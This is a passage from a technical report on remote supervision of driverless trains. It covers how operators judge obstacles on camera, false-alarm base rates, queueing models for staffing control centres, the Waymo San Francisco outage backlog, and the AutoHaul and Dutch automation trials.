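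It is still uncertain how much worse people see from a desk than from a cab. Albers and colleagues note that neither the Dutch nor the Swiss trial measured drivers doing the same tasks on board, and the Swedish comparison relies on questionnaires and interviews. These studies also mostly tested driving, whereas an operator who answers an obstacle call has to look at a stationary scene and decide whether the track is clear.

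### What the operator needs to know

Two further studies looked at what information a remote workplace should provide. For *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver*, Michel, Richard and Berdal (2024) rode in the cab with nine French drivers, for almost an hour and a half each on average. One purpose of the planned desk is to recover a driverless train that has stopped where its automation can no longer continue. The drivers said they judged speed largely from the passing scenery and the noise, and stressed that they must always know where the train is. The researchers had designed a first version of the desk but had not yet tested it with users.

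*Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system* (Cogan and Milius, 2023) describes a workstation built at the Technical University of Berlin and tested in a simulator. Thirteen students tried the first version. For the second, seven train drivers, 11 signallers and eight others supervised the traffic for about two minutes until a sensor failed, then drove the train to the next station. One screen showed the reason for the disruption and what to do. Participants rated their awareness at over 70% and their workload at only 26 to 38 out of 100, depending on the group. An operator with a real obstacle would have a harder time, because no screen could show them what to do.

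The table lists what an operator needs at an obstacle, and how well these studies support each item.

| Information | Why the operator needs it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the stop | Shows where to look | Schackmann and colleagues measured a benefit from directing attention; Cogan and Milius displayed the reason |
| Time since the stop | A long stay makes a persistent obstacle more likely | None of these studies tested it |
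| Video from before the stop | Shows what happened during the approach | Cogan and Milius list a memory of past events but did not test it |
| Location | Shows which track, curve or crossing is in view | Michel and colleagues; Dreßler and colleagues; the Swedish drivers asked for a map |
| Passengers on board | Determines how urgent the decision is | Indirect: participants in Cogan and Milius's training wanted more on managing passengers in emergencies |
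| Nearby trains | Shows whom the obstacle or staff on the track may affect | Michel and colleagues; Cogan and Milius displayed live train positions |

Recorded video deserves more attention than it has had. A driver in the cab would have seen whether a deer ran into the field or disappeared under the front of the train, but the remote operator sees an empty track in both cases. A recording of the last 30 seconds would be enough for a train that braked from 80 km/h, which takes about 21 seconds to stop. The operator could watch it in less time than most of the other choices take.

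### How well drivers recognise obstacles

Drivers in the cab also miss objects, so their performance is a natural benchmark for remote operators. In *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly 43 drivers noticed objects in two simulators, one at DLR and one in Berlin. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 cm on each side, appeared 800 m ahead, on or beside the track. Drivers sounded the horn as soon as they saw one.

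Apparent size had the largest effect on how quickly drivers noticed the cubes. With the other conditions equal, they took about four times as long to notice the cubes that looked smallest as those that looked largest. Low contrast added 25% to the time. Drivers also took 136% longer at 40 km/h than at 100 km/h, perhaps because an object grows more slowly on the screen when the train approaches slowly. An object in front of a stationary train doesn't grow at all, so if growth helps people notice things, the remote operator of a stopped train lacks a useful cue, although the experiment did not test this.

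Driving on sight at 40 km/h, drivers typically noticed a bright 180 cm cube after 1.4 seconds in the DLR simulator but only after 6.4 seconds in the Berlin one. The cube looked almost twice as large on DLR's display, but the simulators also differed in their routes, drivers and placement of the cubes, so size on the display may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is consistent with the complaints about the tablet's small video and suggests that a zoom would help.

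The earlier paper *When Something Is in the Way* (Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues, 2023) compares 25 drivers in the DLR simulator with 70 people who were not train drivers and watched videos online. The drivers' median reaction time was 4.9 seconds for small cubes and 1.5 seconds for large ones. The online group took 4.3 and 1.5 seconds, but they did not have to drive at the same time. The drivers match Cogan and colleagues' DLR group in number, age and experience, so the two papers probably share data and should not count as independent confirmation.

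These times are likely to be better than those in ordinary service. Participants knew that cubes would appear, had a clear view of straight track, and did not have to decide whether an object was dangerous. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) reports that published measurements of this kind are scarce and presents a public dataset of 711. Such measurements cover only how soon a driver notices something, whereas an operator at an obstacle must also be able to conclude that nothing is there.

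### Releasing too easily and refusing too often

The operator can mistakenly approve a movement while an obstacle is still on the track, perhaps because nearly all earlier calls were false alarms. The operator can also hold a train without good reason.

False alarms may encourage careless approval because the operator has learned that alarms usually mean nothing and may also look less carefully. The SkyTrain review similarly warned that staff might be responding more slowly to frequent alarms. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) lists over-reliance and loss of vigilance among the risks of railway automation. But none of the workplace experiments gave participants a long run of false alarms, so they can't show how large the effect would be.

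Unnecessary refusals have a different cause. If a train hits something, investigators will ask who released it, but they are unlikely to ask about an unneeded 20-minute delay. Poor video also gives an operator reason to hesitate. The Swedish study cites earlier work by the same group in which drivers were more cautious at a remote desk than in the cab. Caution is right if the lens is dirty or the view is blocked, but every refusal keeps passengers waiting and may send staff onto the track, which is also risky.

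Experience on the job may make operators careless about approving movements. When they refuse, somebody goes to look and they find out if nothing was there, but they may never learn of a mistaken approval, because the train may push a branch aside without anyone noticing. Railways should therefore review a sample of approved movements using the recorded video and record what staff find after each refusal.

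### A worked example of false alarms

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the operator sees a dark patch on one rail, which could be a piece of metal or a shadow. Such a patch appears in 50% of calls with a real obstacle and in 10% of false alarms. The base rate is the share of calls that involve a real obstacle. The table shows what the patch means in 1,000 calls at different base rates.

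| Calls with a real obstacle | Real obstacles with a patch | False alarms with a patch | Chance that a patch is an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (80%) | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| 100 (10%) | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 10 (1%) | 5 | 99 | 5% |

The operator sees the same image in all three rows. The patch is almost certainly a real obstacle where obstacles are common, but where they are rare it is probably a shadow, and an operator who calls it a shadow will be right 95% of the time.

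Being right 95% of the time is not good enough here. If hitting an obstacle is as bad as 100 unnecessary inspections, the operator should hold the train whenever the chance of an obstacle is above about 1%, as it is in all three rows. In the last row, the operator would hold 104 trains to catch five obstacles. At 20 minutes each, the 99 unnecessary inspections would add 33 hours of delay. Operators under pressure to keep trains moving would find that rule hard to follow, and managers might find it hard to defend.

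The example assumes that the operator examines every picture carefully. If 1% of calls involve a real obstacle and an operator takes ten calls per shift, a real obstacle comes up about once in ten shifts. An operator who released every train without looking would be right 99 times out of 100.

A longer time limit does not solve this, because a false alarm caused by a parked train does not clear by itself. Better detection would help more, as would showing the operator what caused the alarm. Braakman and colleagues found that trains on the next track and people behind the platform safety line both caused false alarms in the Dutch trial. An operator can see both on video. A sensible rule would be to treat an alarm as false only after identifying its cause. If the operator sees nothing, the alarm remains unexplained, and the train should at most creep forward.

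### Rare calls and the time to answer them

Automation may leave people with the work they are least prepared for, because it handles the routine cases and hands over the rest. The person then practises less and faces a harder mix of problems. Dressler and colleagues, who analysed how drivers' tasks change at GoA2 on a Swedish line, expect boredom, fatigue and loss of skill as drivers move from driving to monitoring. A remote operator who takes over only occasionally could lose driving skills even faster, and would have to use them on a train that has just had a problem.

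A stopped train gives the operator time. At 100 km/h, a driver who hesitates for five seconds travels almost 140 m further. An operator with a stationary train can zoom in, watch the recording, ask a colleague and look again, and a minute spent doing this delays the train by only a minute. The evidence on fatigue applies less directly to remote operators, because it comes from drivers who monitor continuously, while an operator on call can do other work.

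While the train is stopped, the operator has time to decide what to do, so loss of skill matters less, provided that operators use the time. An operator who expects another false alarm may answer within seconds, especially when other trains are waiting. More time also doesn't help if the camera does not show the object. The advantage disappears once the operator starts to drive, because they then have to judge speed and braking distance on video while the train is moving. Loss of skill is therefore a stronger objection to remote driving than to remote assistance.

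### Four remedies

A second view can show what the first one misses. The Swedish drivers wanted several camera angles and a zoom, and Cogan and Milius list cameras at several angles among a remote operator's needs. If two cameras each fail to show an obstacle in 10% of cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail in only 1%. Cameras on the same train will fail together more often than that, because darkness, rain and low sun affect them all. Where available, a camera at the trackside or on a train passing slowly on the next track would add more than another camera on the same train. A colleague could also look at the same picture, preferably before hearing the first operator's opinion.

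A required checklist is meant to keep the operator from rushing. Before releasing a train, the operator might have to identify the cause of the alarm, examine the area by the coupler and watch the recording. Spending thirty seconds on this seems reasonable when the alternative is sending someone out. Operators may tick the boxes out of habit, so they should have to enter findings, such as the distance to the object, which the system can compare with the sensor data. The nearest evidence comes from Schackmann and colleagues, who tested attention-guiding calls rather than a checklist. The calls helped people find the problem without reducing their awareness of the rest of the scene.

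Practice on recorded cases is the most direct way to address the base-rate problem. In the example above, an operator sees one real obstacle in about 100 calls. Adding one recorded obstacle to the ten ordinary calls in each shift would raise the share of calls with an obstacle to 10%. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. The recordings should also include clear tracks, or operators will learn to refuse every practice call. The system must keep practice calls separate from live trains so that an operator's answer to a practice call can never move a train. Cogan and Milius's training consisted of online presentations and courses. Participants rated it 3.5 out of 5 and said that it improved their understanding, but their feedback does not show that they would judge an obstacle better.

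Regular manual driving keeps up the skills needed for remote driving, such as braking to a target and knowing the route. Cogan and Milius list daily test runs by human drivers among the good practices from Nuremberg's automated metro. These runs also let someone see the line directly rather than through a camera. They are less likely to help operators judge a still picture, since the train drivers in Schackmann and colleagues' experiment had no clear advantage in finding the reason for a call.

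A second view and practice on recorded cases seem most worth providing to help operators decide whether to release a stopped train, and a short checklist would be easy to add. Manual driving practice matters more where operators will often have to drive, and some of it should take place at the remote desk, where they will need the skill.

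## How many operators a fleet needs

Most of the possible saving comes from sharing operators among trains. If each train has its own remote operator, the railway still pays one wage per train, plus the cost of cameras, a data link and a control centre. A shared operator may be busy when a train needs help, so the design has to account for the wait as well as the time limit.

Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026), in *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*, conclude that remote driving is not viable for a passenger operator as long as a second driver has to ride on the train, as in the Dutch trial. They propose driving trains between locations with nobody in the cab as a first worthwhile step, even if staff on site still have to prepare and couple the trains.

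### Savings with one operator per train

Remote driving can save some staff time even if each operator drives only one train at a time, because operators no longer travel between trains. Albers and colleagues calculated the staff time for a single train movement at four Dutch locations.

| Location | Driver on board | Remote driving | Saving | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enschede | 19.5 min | 12.0 min | 38.5% | No walking to, from or along the train |
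| Groningen | 45.9 min | 12.4 min | 72.9% | No taxi back to the station |
| Utrecht | 26.4 min | 25.5 min | 3.4% | Less walking, but someone on site must set the points |
| Lelystad | 45.4 min | 29.4 min | 35.0% | No taxi, but someone on site must set the points |

The average saving is 37.5%. This does not show that remote driving would meet the research programme's target, which is a 30% increase in productive hours, a different quantity. Shorter tasks save money only if the railway can fill the freed time or roster fewer people. Albers and colleagues warn that a yard with both remote and conventional trains might need more staff.

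The figures are also calculations, and some of the assumptions favour remote driving. The taxi journey at Groningen includes a 15-minute allowance for late taxis and traffic, and without it the saving falls from 73% to 60%. Albers and colleagues assume that remote driving is as fast as driving from the cab, but some drivers in the Swiss trial found that it took up to 50% longer. If the two movements at Enschede took that much longer, the saving there would fall from 38.5% to 23%. Albers and colleagues also leave out breakdowns, stranded trains and the extra breaks that desk work may require. They strongly advise against drawing definitive conclusions from four examples.

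### How many trains per operator

One operator can cover several trains more easily when the trains drive themselves. Funke and colleagues do not say how many trains one supervisor could watch, and they doubt that one remote driver will ever control more than one train at a time.

Road vehicles provide a figure, though not a very useful one for trains. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer requests from the cars and do not monitor them continuously.

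A railway can't copy this ratio without knowing how often the cars call and how long each call takes. Seventy agents who were busy half the time could answer 2,100 one-minute calls an hour, or 350 six-minute calls. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies in a US Senate inquiry, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

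The control centre also has staff other than operators. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) separates the remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time, from a fleet manager, who oversees all of them and decides which requests come first. It cites researchers who argue that nobody can do both jobs at once, although one person might fill both roles in a small fleet.

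Aurora (2026), a company that runs driverless lorries, describes 12-hour shifts for its remote staff, who work three days one week and four the next. This averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one desk around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes four people, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

### The wait for an operator

The standard way to estimate the wait is a formula called Erlang C, after the Danish mathematician who studied queues in telephone exchanges. It assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that their lengths vary randomly around an average, and that the next free operator takes the call that has waited longest. It needs three quantities:

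- H is the average handling time, which is how long a call occupies an operator.
- a is the load, the number of calls per hour multiplied by H in hours. It equals the average number of operators at work.
- n is the number of operators on duty.

If n is not greater than a, the queue keeps growing. Otherwise, the probability that a call has to wait is

P = A / (A + B)

where

A = (aⁿ/n!) · n/(n − a)

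B = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

and the mean wait, counting the calls that an operator answers at once as zero, is

W = P·H/(n − a)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet makes 120 obstacle stops an hour and 12.5% of them lead to a call, as with the 72-second time limit in the earlier example. The operators then get 15 calls an hour. Each call takes an operator 6 minutes, including calls to the signaller and a short written record, so the load is 1.5. With three operators, A is 1.125 and B is 3.625. P is then 0.24, and the mean wait is 0.24 × 6/1.5, or just under a minute.

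| Operators | Share of time busy | Calls that have to wait | Mean wait | Calls that wait over 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | All, eventually | Grows without limit | All, eventually |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 7.7 min | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 24% | 57 s | 11% |
| 4 | 38% | 7% | 11 s | 2% |

Two operators can handle the calls, but trains wait almost eight minutes on average because calls tend to bunch up. To keep waits short, operators must be free much of the time, and a manager may mistake this idle time for overstaffing.

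Some trains wait much longer than the average. With three operators, about three-quarters of calls get an immediate answer, and the rest wait four minutes on average. If the control centre sent staff to any train that had waited three minutes for an answer, as in the earlier example, it would send them almost twice an hour just because the operators were busy. With a fourth operator, this would happen about once every three hours.

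If the 120 stops come from a fleet of 240 trains, three operators would be one for every 80 trains. If each train had its own operator, each operator would receive a call about once every 16 hours.

Handling time matters as much as the number of calls. If operators often had to drive trains past obstacles themselves, so that the average call took 10 minutes instead of 6, the mean wait with three operators would rise from 57 seconds to 14 minutes. The longer wait is another reason to prefer remote assistance where the automation still works.

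### Setting the time limit and staffing together

A shorter time limit produces more calls. With a limit of 20 seconds, 43% of stops in the example lead to a call, or about 52 calls an hour. If each call still takes 6 minutes, the load is 5.2, and the fleet needs at least six operators to keep the queue from growing. With six, trains would wait 4.6 minutes on average, and it would take eight to bring the average below a minute.

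This probably overstates the difference, since most of the extra calls would be about deer that are about to leave the track. If an operator could handle each extra call in one minute, the load would be only 2.1. A railway should therefore measure handling times separately for obstacles that soon leave and obstacles that stay.

The best time limit also depends on the number of operators. The earlier calculation counted each call as 100 seconds of delay to one train, but left out any time the train spends queuing for an operator. With two operators and a limit of 72 seconds, including the queue raises the average delay counted per stop from 37 to 95 seconds. A longer limit reduces the number of calls, which shortens the queue for the trains that still have to call. The table gives the limit with the lowest total delay for each number of operators.

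| Operators | Best time limit | Mean wait for an answer | Cost of an average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122 s | 3.6 min | 62 |
| 3 | 93 s | 36 s | 42 |
| 4 | 80 s | 8 s | 38 |

A third operator saves about 41 minutes of train delay every hour, and a fourth saves about 7 more. The railway can compare these savings with an operator's hourly cost, provided that the 100 seconds for a call does not already include wages. In this example, a third operator is probably worth paying for, but whether a fourth is depends on how much the railway values a minute of delay.

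With two operators, a train would wait over five and a half minutes on average before anyone looked at its camera. Based on the SkyTrain evidence, the wait, the answer and the decision should together take no more than about ten minutes, so the wait alone would use more than half of that time.

### When many trains call at once

Erlang C assumes that trains call for help independently of one another. A storm breaks this assumption when it brings down trees across a region within an hour. A power cut can also stop every train on a line, and a faulty software update might make the entire fleet mistake shadows for obstacles and brake.

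Suppose that calls in the example rise from 15 to 60 an hour for one hour. Three operators can handle 30 an hour, so by the end of the hour 30 trains are waiting, and the next one to call will wait an hour. At SkyTrain, passengers began to leave stopped trains after about 30 minutes. When calls return to normal, the operators clear only 15 more an hour than arrive, so they need another two hours to clear the queue. A fourth operator would cut the longest wait to 30 minutes and the time needed to clear the queue to about 50 minutes.

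A substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

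Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above normal, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m. it logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest.

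These 1,593 stops involved at most 829 cars, because only that many Waymo cars were in the affected area at any point in those 11 hours. Some later accounts mistakenly reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says not all of the stops were at dark signals, since some were due to congestion or other drivers. It at first withheld the numbers as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It has not published how long the cars waited for an agent, which a queue model would need.

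The backlog also affected Waymo's phone line for emergency services, where one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. A stopped train is less likely to block emergency vehicles, unless it is standing across a level crossing.

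Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). This seems right, because it is reasonable for any single car to ask for confirmation at a dark traffic signal. Waymo says it introduced these checks early in its deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. A railway could make the same mistake if it kept using a trial's cautious rule for calling operators after growing from two trains to 200.

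An event that causes many calls may also disrupt the network they depend on. The San Francisco outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In the Dutch rail trial, a music festival with 17,500 visitors near the track was enough to affect network quality, as Albers and colleagues note. A train that cannot reach the control centre does not appear in its queue, which is another reason for the centre to time stopped trains itself.

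### Choices under overload

A railway cannot staff every shift for the worst storm of the decade, so it has to decide in advance what to do when calls exceed capacity. The control centre must first notice the surge. Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At 15 calls an hour, eight or more calls would arrive by chance in about 0.4% of ten-minute periods, so eight calls in ten minutes would be a sensible trigger for a similar alert in the example fleet.

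**Order of priority.** Operators should first take calls about a possible casualty, then calls from trains with passengers in a tunnel or extreme heat, then calls from trains that block others. Suppose a fifth of the calls in the example are urgent and only two operators are on duty. If urgent calls go to the front of the queue, their mean wait falls from 7.7 minutes to 2.3, while the mean wait for the others rises to 9.1. Even in the storm, with three operators and 60 calls an hour, urgent calls would wait three or four minutes on average, although some of the others would wait more than an hour.

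The best order also depends on where the vehicles are. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some of the stalled taxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. Likewise, a train can't continue if another is standing on the track ahead, even if nothing else is in its way. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage, according to SFCTA.

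**Pooling between centres.** If two centres each handle half of the example fleet with two operators, the mean wait is 59 seconds, but it falls to 11 seconds if all four operators share one queue. Three pooled operators would give about the same wait as four split between two centres. Pooling helps most when the centres cover regions with different weather. It requires operators to be qualified for both regions' lines, since they are otherwise not allowed to help with the other region's trains.

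A longer wait before a train calls an operator prevents calls only if the obstacles are transient. Raising the time limit from 72 to 122 seconds cuts the share of stops that lead to a call from 12.5% to 10.2%. No limit can bring that share below 10%, because 10% of stops involve persistent obstacles, and a storm that brings down trees would raise that figure. A longer limit can still postpone calls from low-risk stops, such as an empty train on its way to a depot, until the operators have dealt with the urgent ones. The longer limit should not apply if the obstacle may be a person.

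The control centre can also prevent calls. Waymo can now tell its fleet about a regional power cut so that cars do not need to contact an agent at traffic lights that are out, as its product director explains in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes a human check, which is easier to justify for a known kind of traffic light failure than for an unknown object on the rails. A railway could instead hold trains at platforms, where passengers can get out, until the storm has passed. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged. In the storm example, holding the trains after 15 minutes would leave seven or eight calls in the queue instead of 30. The best protection against a faulty software update is to install each update on a few trains first.

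Some trains will need a person on site however many operators are available. In San Francisco, Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers moved two, according to KQED. City officials objected to emergency crews acting as roadside assistance. A railway can rely on these crews even less, because they probably can't drive a train. It therefore needs its own staff within reach of each line, and should send them out early in a storm, since blocked roads may slow them down too. During a surge, the control centre could send someone to a train that is still waiting for an operator if its sensors register a large object that has not moved. The trip would be wasted if the operator then found the track clear, but a crew would reach a fallen tree sooner.

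## How working railways and trials handle a blocked track

None of the seven railways and trials below has published a time limit for calling a person to an obstacle. Some don't need a limit because they bring in a person after every stop. Others let the train continue once the track is clear and, because they are trials, keep a driver on board to deal with any obstacle that stays. Only SkyTrain in Vancouver and AutoHaul, a network of ore trains in Western Australia, carry regular traffic without drivers. Both detect obstacles mainly with sensors beside the track, whereas the European trials put the sensors on the train.

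### SkyTrain: every alarm is a call

Under the procedure that McNeil Management Services reviewed, an attendant had to go to the platform after every detection at a SkyTrain station before service could resume. Because every alarm called for an attendant, there was no need to time how long an obstacle stayed on the track.

An attendant on the platform can look under the platform edge or ask passengers what fell, which a remote operator with a camera cannot do. A compact metro can manage about 15 such checks a day, but with difficulty. On a regional railway, obstacles can appear anywhere along the line, and the nearest member of staff may be an hour away by road.

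Fixed sensors have two advantages that are hard to reproduce on a train. They can raise the alarm while the train is still far away, and the control centre knows exactly which piece of track they cover. A camera system on a moving train has to identify which track an object is on, and the one on the Dutch passenger train sometimes did this incorrectly in curves.

### AutoHaul: lasers at the level crossings

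The mining company Rio Tinto runs ore trains from 16 mines to four port terminals in the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia. Most of these trains have had nobody on board since the end of 2018. A typical train is 2.5 km long and weighs 28,000 tonnes (Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues, *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*). Automatic train operation (ATO) drives it under the European Train Control System (ETCS), and controllers supervise it from Perth, more than 1,500 km away. By 2022, the trains had covered over 30 million km without drivers (Hughes, 2022, *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety*).

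Level crossings are an obvious place for an obstacle. AutoHaul territory has 47 public crossings that warn road users when a train is coming. Hughes, an engineer at Rio Tinto, puts the stopping distance of a loaded train at more than 700 m. The longest detection range in the European trials below was about 450 m, for a freight wagon, so similar sensors on an ore train would detect a stuck lorry too late. Rio Tinto therefore put lidar scanners, which measure distances with laser light, at the crossings.

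According to Railway Gazette, if the scanners detect an obstruction, the system automatically shortens the approaching train's movement authority so that it ends before the crossing. The train brakes as it would for any other end of authority. Once the obstruction has gone, the train receives a new authority and proceeds. It is unclear whether a controller must approve the new authority first. Controllers can view each crossing through two cameras on opposite sides, and streetlights come on when something obstructs the crossing or somebody opens the live video.

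A crossing detector has to tolerate vehicles that are driving across. Hughes lists one event in which a truck was in the obstruction zone "too long" and the train then stopped about 55 m short of the crossing. That wording suggests a timer, though Hughes gives no figure for it. If there is a timer, it is the closest thing to a persistence limit on any of the seven systems, but it determines when the train has to stop, not when a person gets a call. A fixed sensor can wait like this because the train may still be kilometres away.

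The scanners also have trouble with wildlife, vegetation, the sun, dust, maintenance workers, trains on the neighbouring track and the crossing's own reflective barriers. The barriers are an awkward source of false alarms because they move every time a train approaches.

Hughes acknowledges that the system has had "no true success" because Rio Tinto has been lucky enough not to need it. Apart from the truck, the examples include a vehicle that drove around the barriers and triggered an automatic emergency intervention on the train. Thirty million kilometres is strong evidence that the trains can drive themselves, but much weaker evidence of how well the railway deals with obstacles, because there have been few serious ones.

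The scanners cannot prevent a collision with a vehicle that enters the crossing just ahead of the train, although a driver could rarely do so either. They also cover only the crossings. Yusuf and colleagues list the events that stop a train automatically: crossing obstructions, critical equipment failures, alarms from trackside detectors for dragging parts or hot bearings, and collisions that the train itself detects. The list includes no way to detect a cow or a boulder ahead on the open line. At best, the train would register the impact and stop, and staff in Perth would review the video. In 2022 Rio Tinto was still planning a system of cameras and other sensors to fill this gap.

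Creeping past an obstacle would also be slow on this railway. A 2.5 km train takes half an hour to pass a fixed point at 5 km/h, and a worker inspecting the train on foot takes about as long to walk its length.

### A recovery that ended in a collision

On 13 May 2024, a loaded AutoHaul ore train stood disabled about 80 km from Karratha when another train ran into it. Australia's rail safety regulator said the second train was a recovery train on its way to help, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation*.

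The dispute is about a command called the on-site override. The Mining and Energy Union says Rio Tinto had introduced it recently, after a collision at Marandoo, to prevent accidents when recovery locomotives move up to a disabled train. The union believes controllers sent the command to the wrong train. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports that Rio Tinto suspended the override during the investigation but said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe. The company also said nobody was near the collision, but the union said workers repairing the train had to get away after a mayday call.

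There is little official information about the accident. The regulator's enquiries initially focused on how the signalling worked and whether people followed it. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports that the impact derailed 22 wagons and that the federal accident investigator decided not to pursue the case. The union's account of the cause therefore remains an allegation, although the suspension of the override is consistent with it.

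If the union is right, the automation followed a person's command, but the person had picked the wrong train. Removing a disabled train means sending another onto occupied track, which train protection normally prevents. Safety then depends on giving the right command to the right train. A remote operator who chooses from a list of similar trains runs the same risk. Showing the train's number on the screen is probably too weak a safeguard for such a command. The system could also compare the positions of the train receiving the command and the train that needs help, and reject the command if they don't match.

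### Hengelo–Enschede: automatic running among other trains

The Dutch passenger train cited in earlier sections ran automatically between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The railway NS operated it on 8 km of double track shared with regional, intercity, international and freight trains. Braakman and colleagues report 49 runs in GoA4 mode, covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes. Runs therefore averaged 8 km and 12 minutes, at about 40 km/h.

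The train carried no passengers, but it always had staff on board. A safety driver could take over at any moment, a test supervisor could stop the run, and a test leader followed the test plan. In some tests, remote drivers also took part from a control centre in Utrecht, 116 km away.

The figure of 49 leaves out runs that staff drove manually for technical or operational reasons, so it is not a success rate. The first week of GoA4 testing was difficult, and in the early days the safety driver had to step in when the train approached obstacles, lost its position, or would not resume automatic running after the intermediate stop. The system was reasonably stable by the start of the second and final week. Once the obstacle system had matured, it needed no further intervention.

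The obstacle tests took place at low speed in yards. At a private yard in Amersfoort, the team measured detection ranges with the train standing still and checked that it would not move off while a person stood in front of it. At Enschede, they placed a mannequin on a shunting track, in daylight and dry weather, and let the train approach at 20 km/h. They did at least ten runs with mannequins. They also ran the train towards buffer stops and other trains, and once they had fixed the early faults, it consistently stopped at least 15 m short.

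Braakman and colleagues report that the system detected every real obstacle in these tests. That is encouraging, but a system that missed one person in ten would still get through ten runs without a miss about a third of the time. In a separate set of 600 pictures, the image-recognition software missed some objects, mainly distant ones and those in crowds or groups of parked vehicles.

The false alarms only made the train slow down in stations, when people stood near the platform edge but behind the safety line. On a busy passenger service this could happen at almost every platform, which would delay the train but never require an operator.

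A bigger limitation is that the software was trained to recognise only people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops. It had no category for a deer or a fallen tree, the two obstacles that a time limit is mainly meant to tell apart. A separate method for detecting any solid shape in the lidar data showed promise in the yard, but the team did not use lidar in the moving tests, to keep the system simple.

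On the main line, protection against obstacles depended on the safety driver, because the train often ran too fast to stop within the camera's range. Braakman and colleagues give the trial's top speed as 80 km/h in one place and 125 km/h in others, and from 125 km/h the stopping distance would be about 580 m. They suggest considering 30 km/h for most of the route, which would make the 8 km take at least 16 minutes instead of 12. The delay would matter little for an empty train on its way to a siding, provided that it is also acceptable for the faster trains behind.

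### The remote takeover at Hengelo–Enschede

The handoff to Utrecht worked in two situations. In the first, a remote operator watching the train braked it, which interrupted the automatic run. Once the train had stopped, the operator switched to remote driving and carried on. In the second, the train stopped by itself because it had lost a condition for automatic running, such as a working perception system or a reliable position, and the operator took over in the same way. Braakman and colleagues don't say how long these takeovers took or how many there were.

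Neither handoff was triggered by an obstacle staying on the track too long, and the trial report describes no timer that would trigger one. If someone had left the mannequin on the track, the train would have waited in front of it until a person intervened. This hardly mattered with three people on board. The trial therefore tested how an operator takes control, but not how an obstacle triggers a call to one.

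Most of the obstacles in the moving tests were buffer stops, or trains that the test train was about to couple to. Both stayed on the track, but neither needed an operator. The onboard computer could treat a halt at a buffer stop as the end of the journey, even if the train had not quite reached its planned stopping point. A timer that calls the control centre about persistent obstacles would need the same exception, or it might call every time a train arrived at its siding.

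Braakman and colleagues tested only what they call the "happy flow", deliberately excluding infrastructure failures, train faults and emergencies. The tests also included no darkness or severe weather. The team concludes that the core functions worked in a real railway environment, but that the train is not a complete system ready for service.

### Oosterhout: longer range, no signals

An earlier Dutch trial used sensors with a much longer range, but in a more difficult setting. Between 2020 and 2022, the infrastructure manager ProRail, the freight company Lineas and the manufacturer Alstom automated a diesel shunting locomotive at Oosterhout, in a yard with no signals or active train protection. The locomotive ran at up to 30 km/h. A driver was always on board, and there was no remote operator.

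The table compares the distances at which the two Dutch systems detected objects.

| Object | Oosterhout: radar and cameras | Hengelo–Enschede: stereo camera | Hengelo–Enschede: lidar and zoom camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 300 m | 50 m | 70 m |
| Wagon or train | 450 m | 70 m | 90 m |
| Car | 300 m | No range given | No range given |
| Buffer stop | No range given | 70 m | 90 m |

The figures are not quite comparable, because Braakman and colleagues give the range at which detection was consistent, while ProRail gives approximate values and says it has no statistical proof. But the sixfold difference in detection range for people is probably too large for differing definitions to explain. Oosterhout combined radar with several cameras, one of which covered up to a kilometre. The zoom camera on the Hengelo train could also detect objects beyond 90 m, but the lidar returned too few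 points at that distance to show whether they were on the track.

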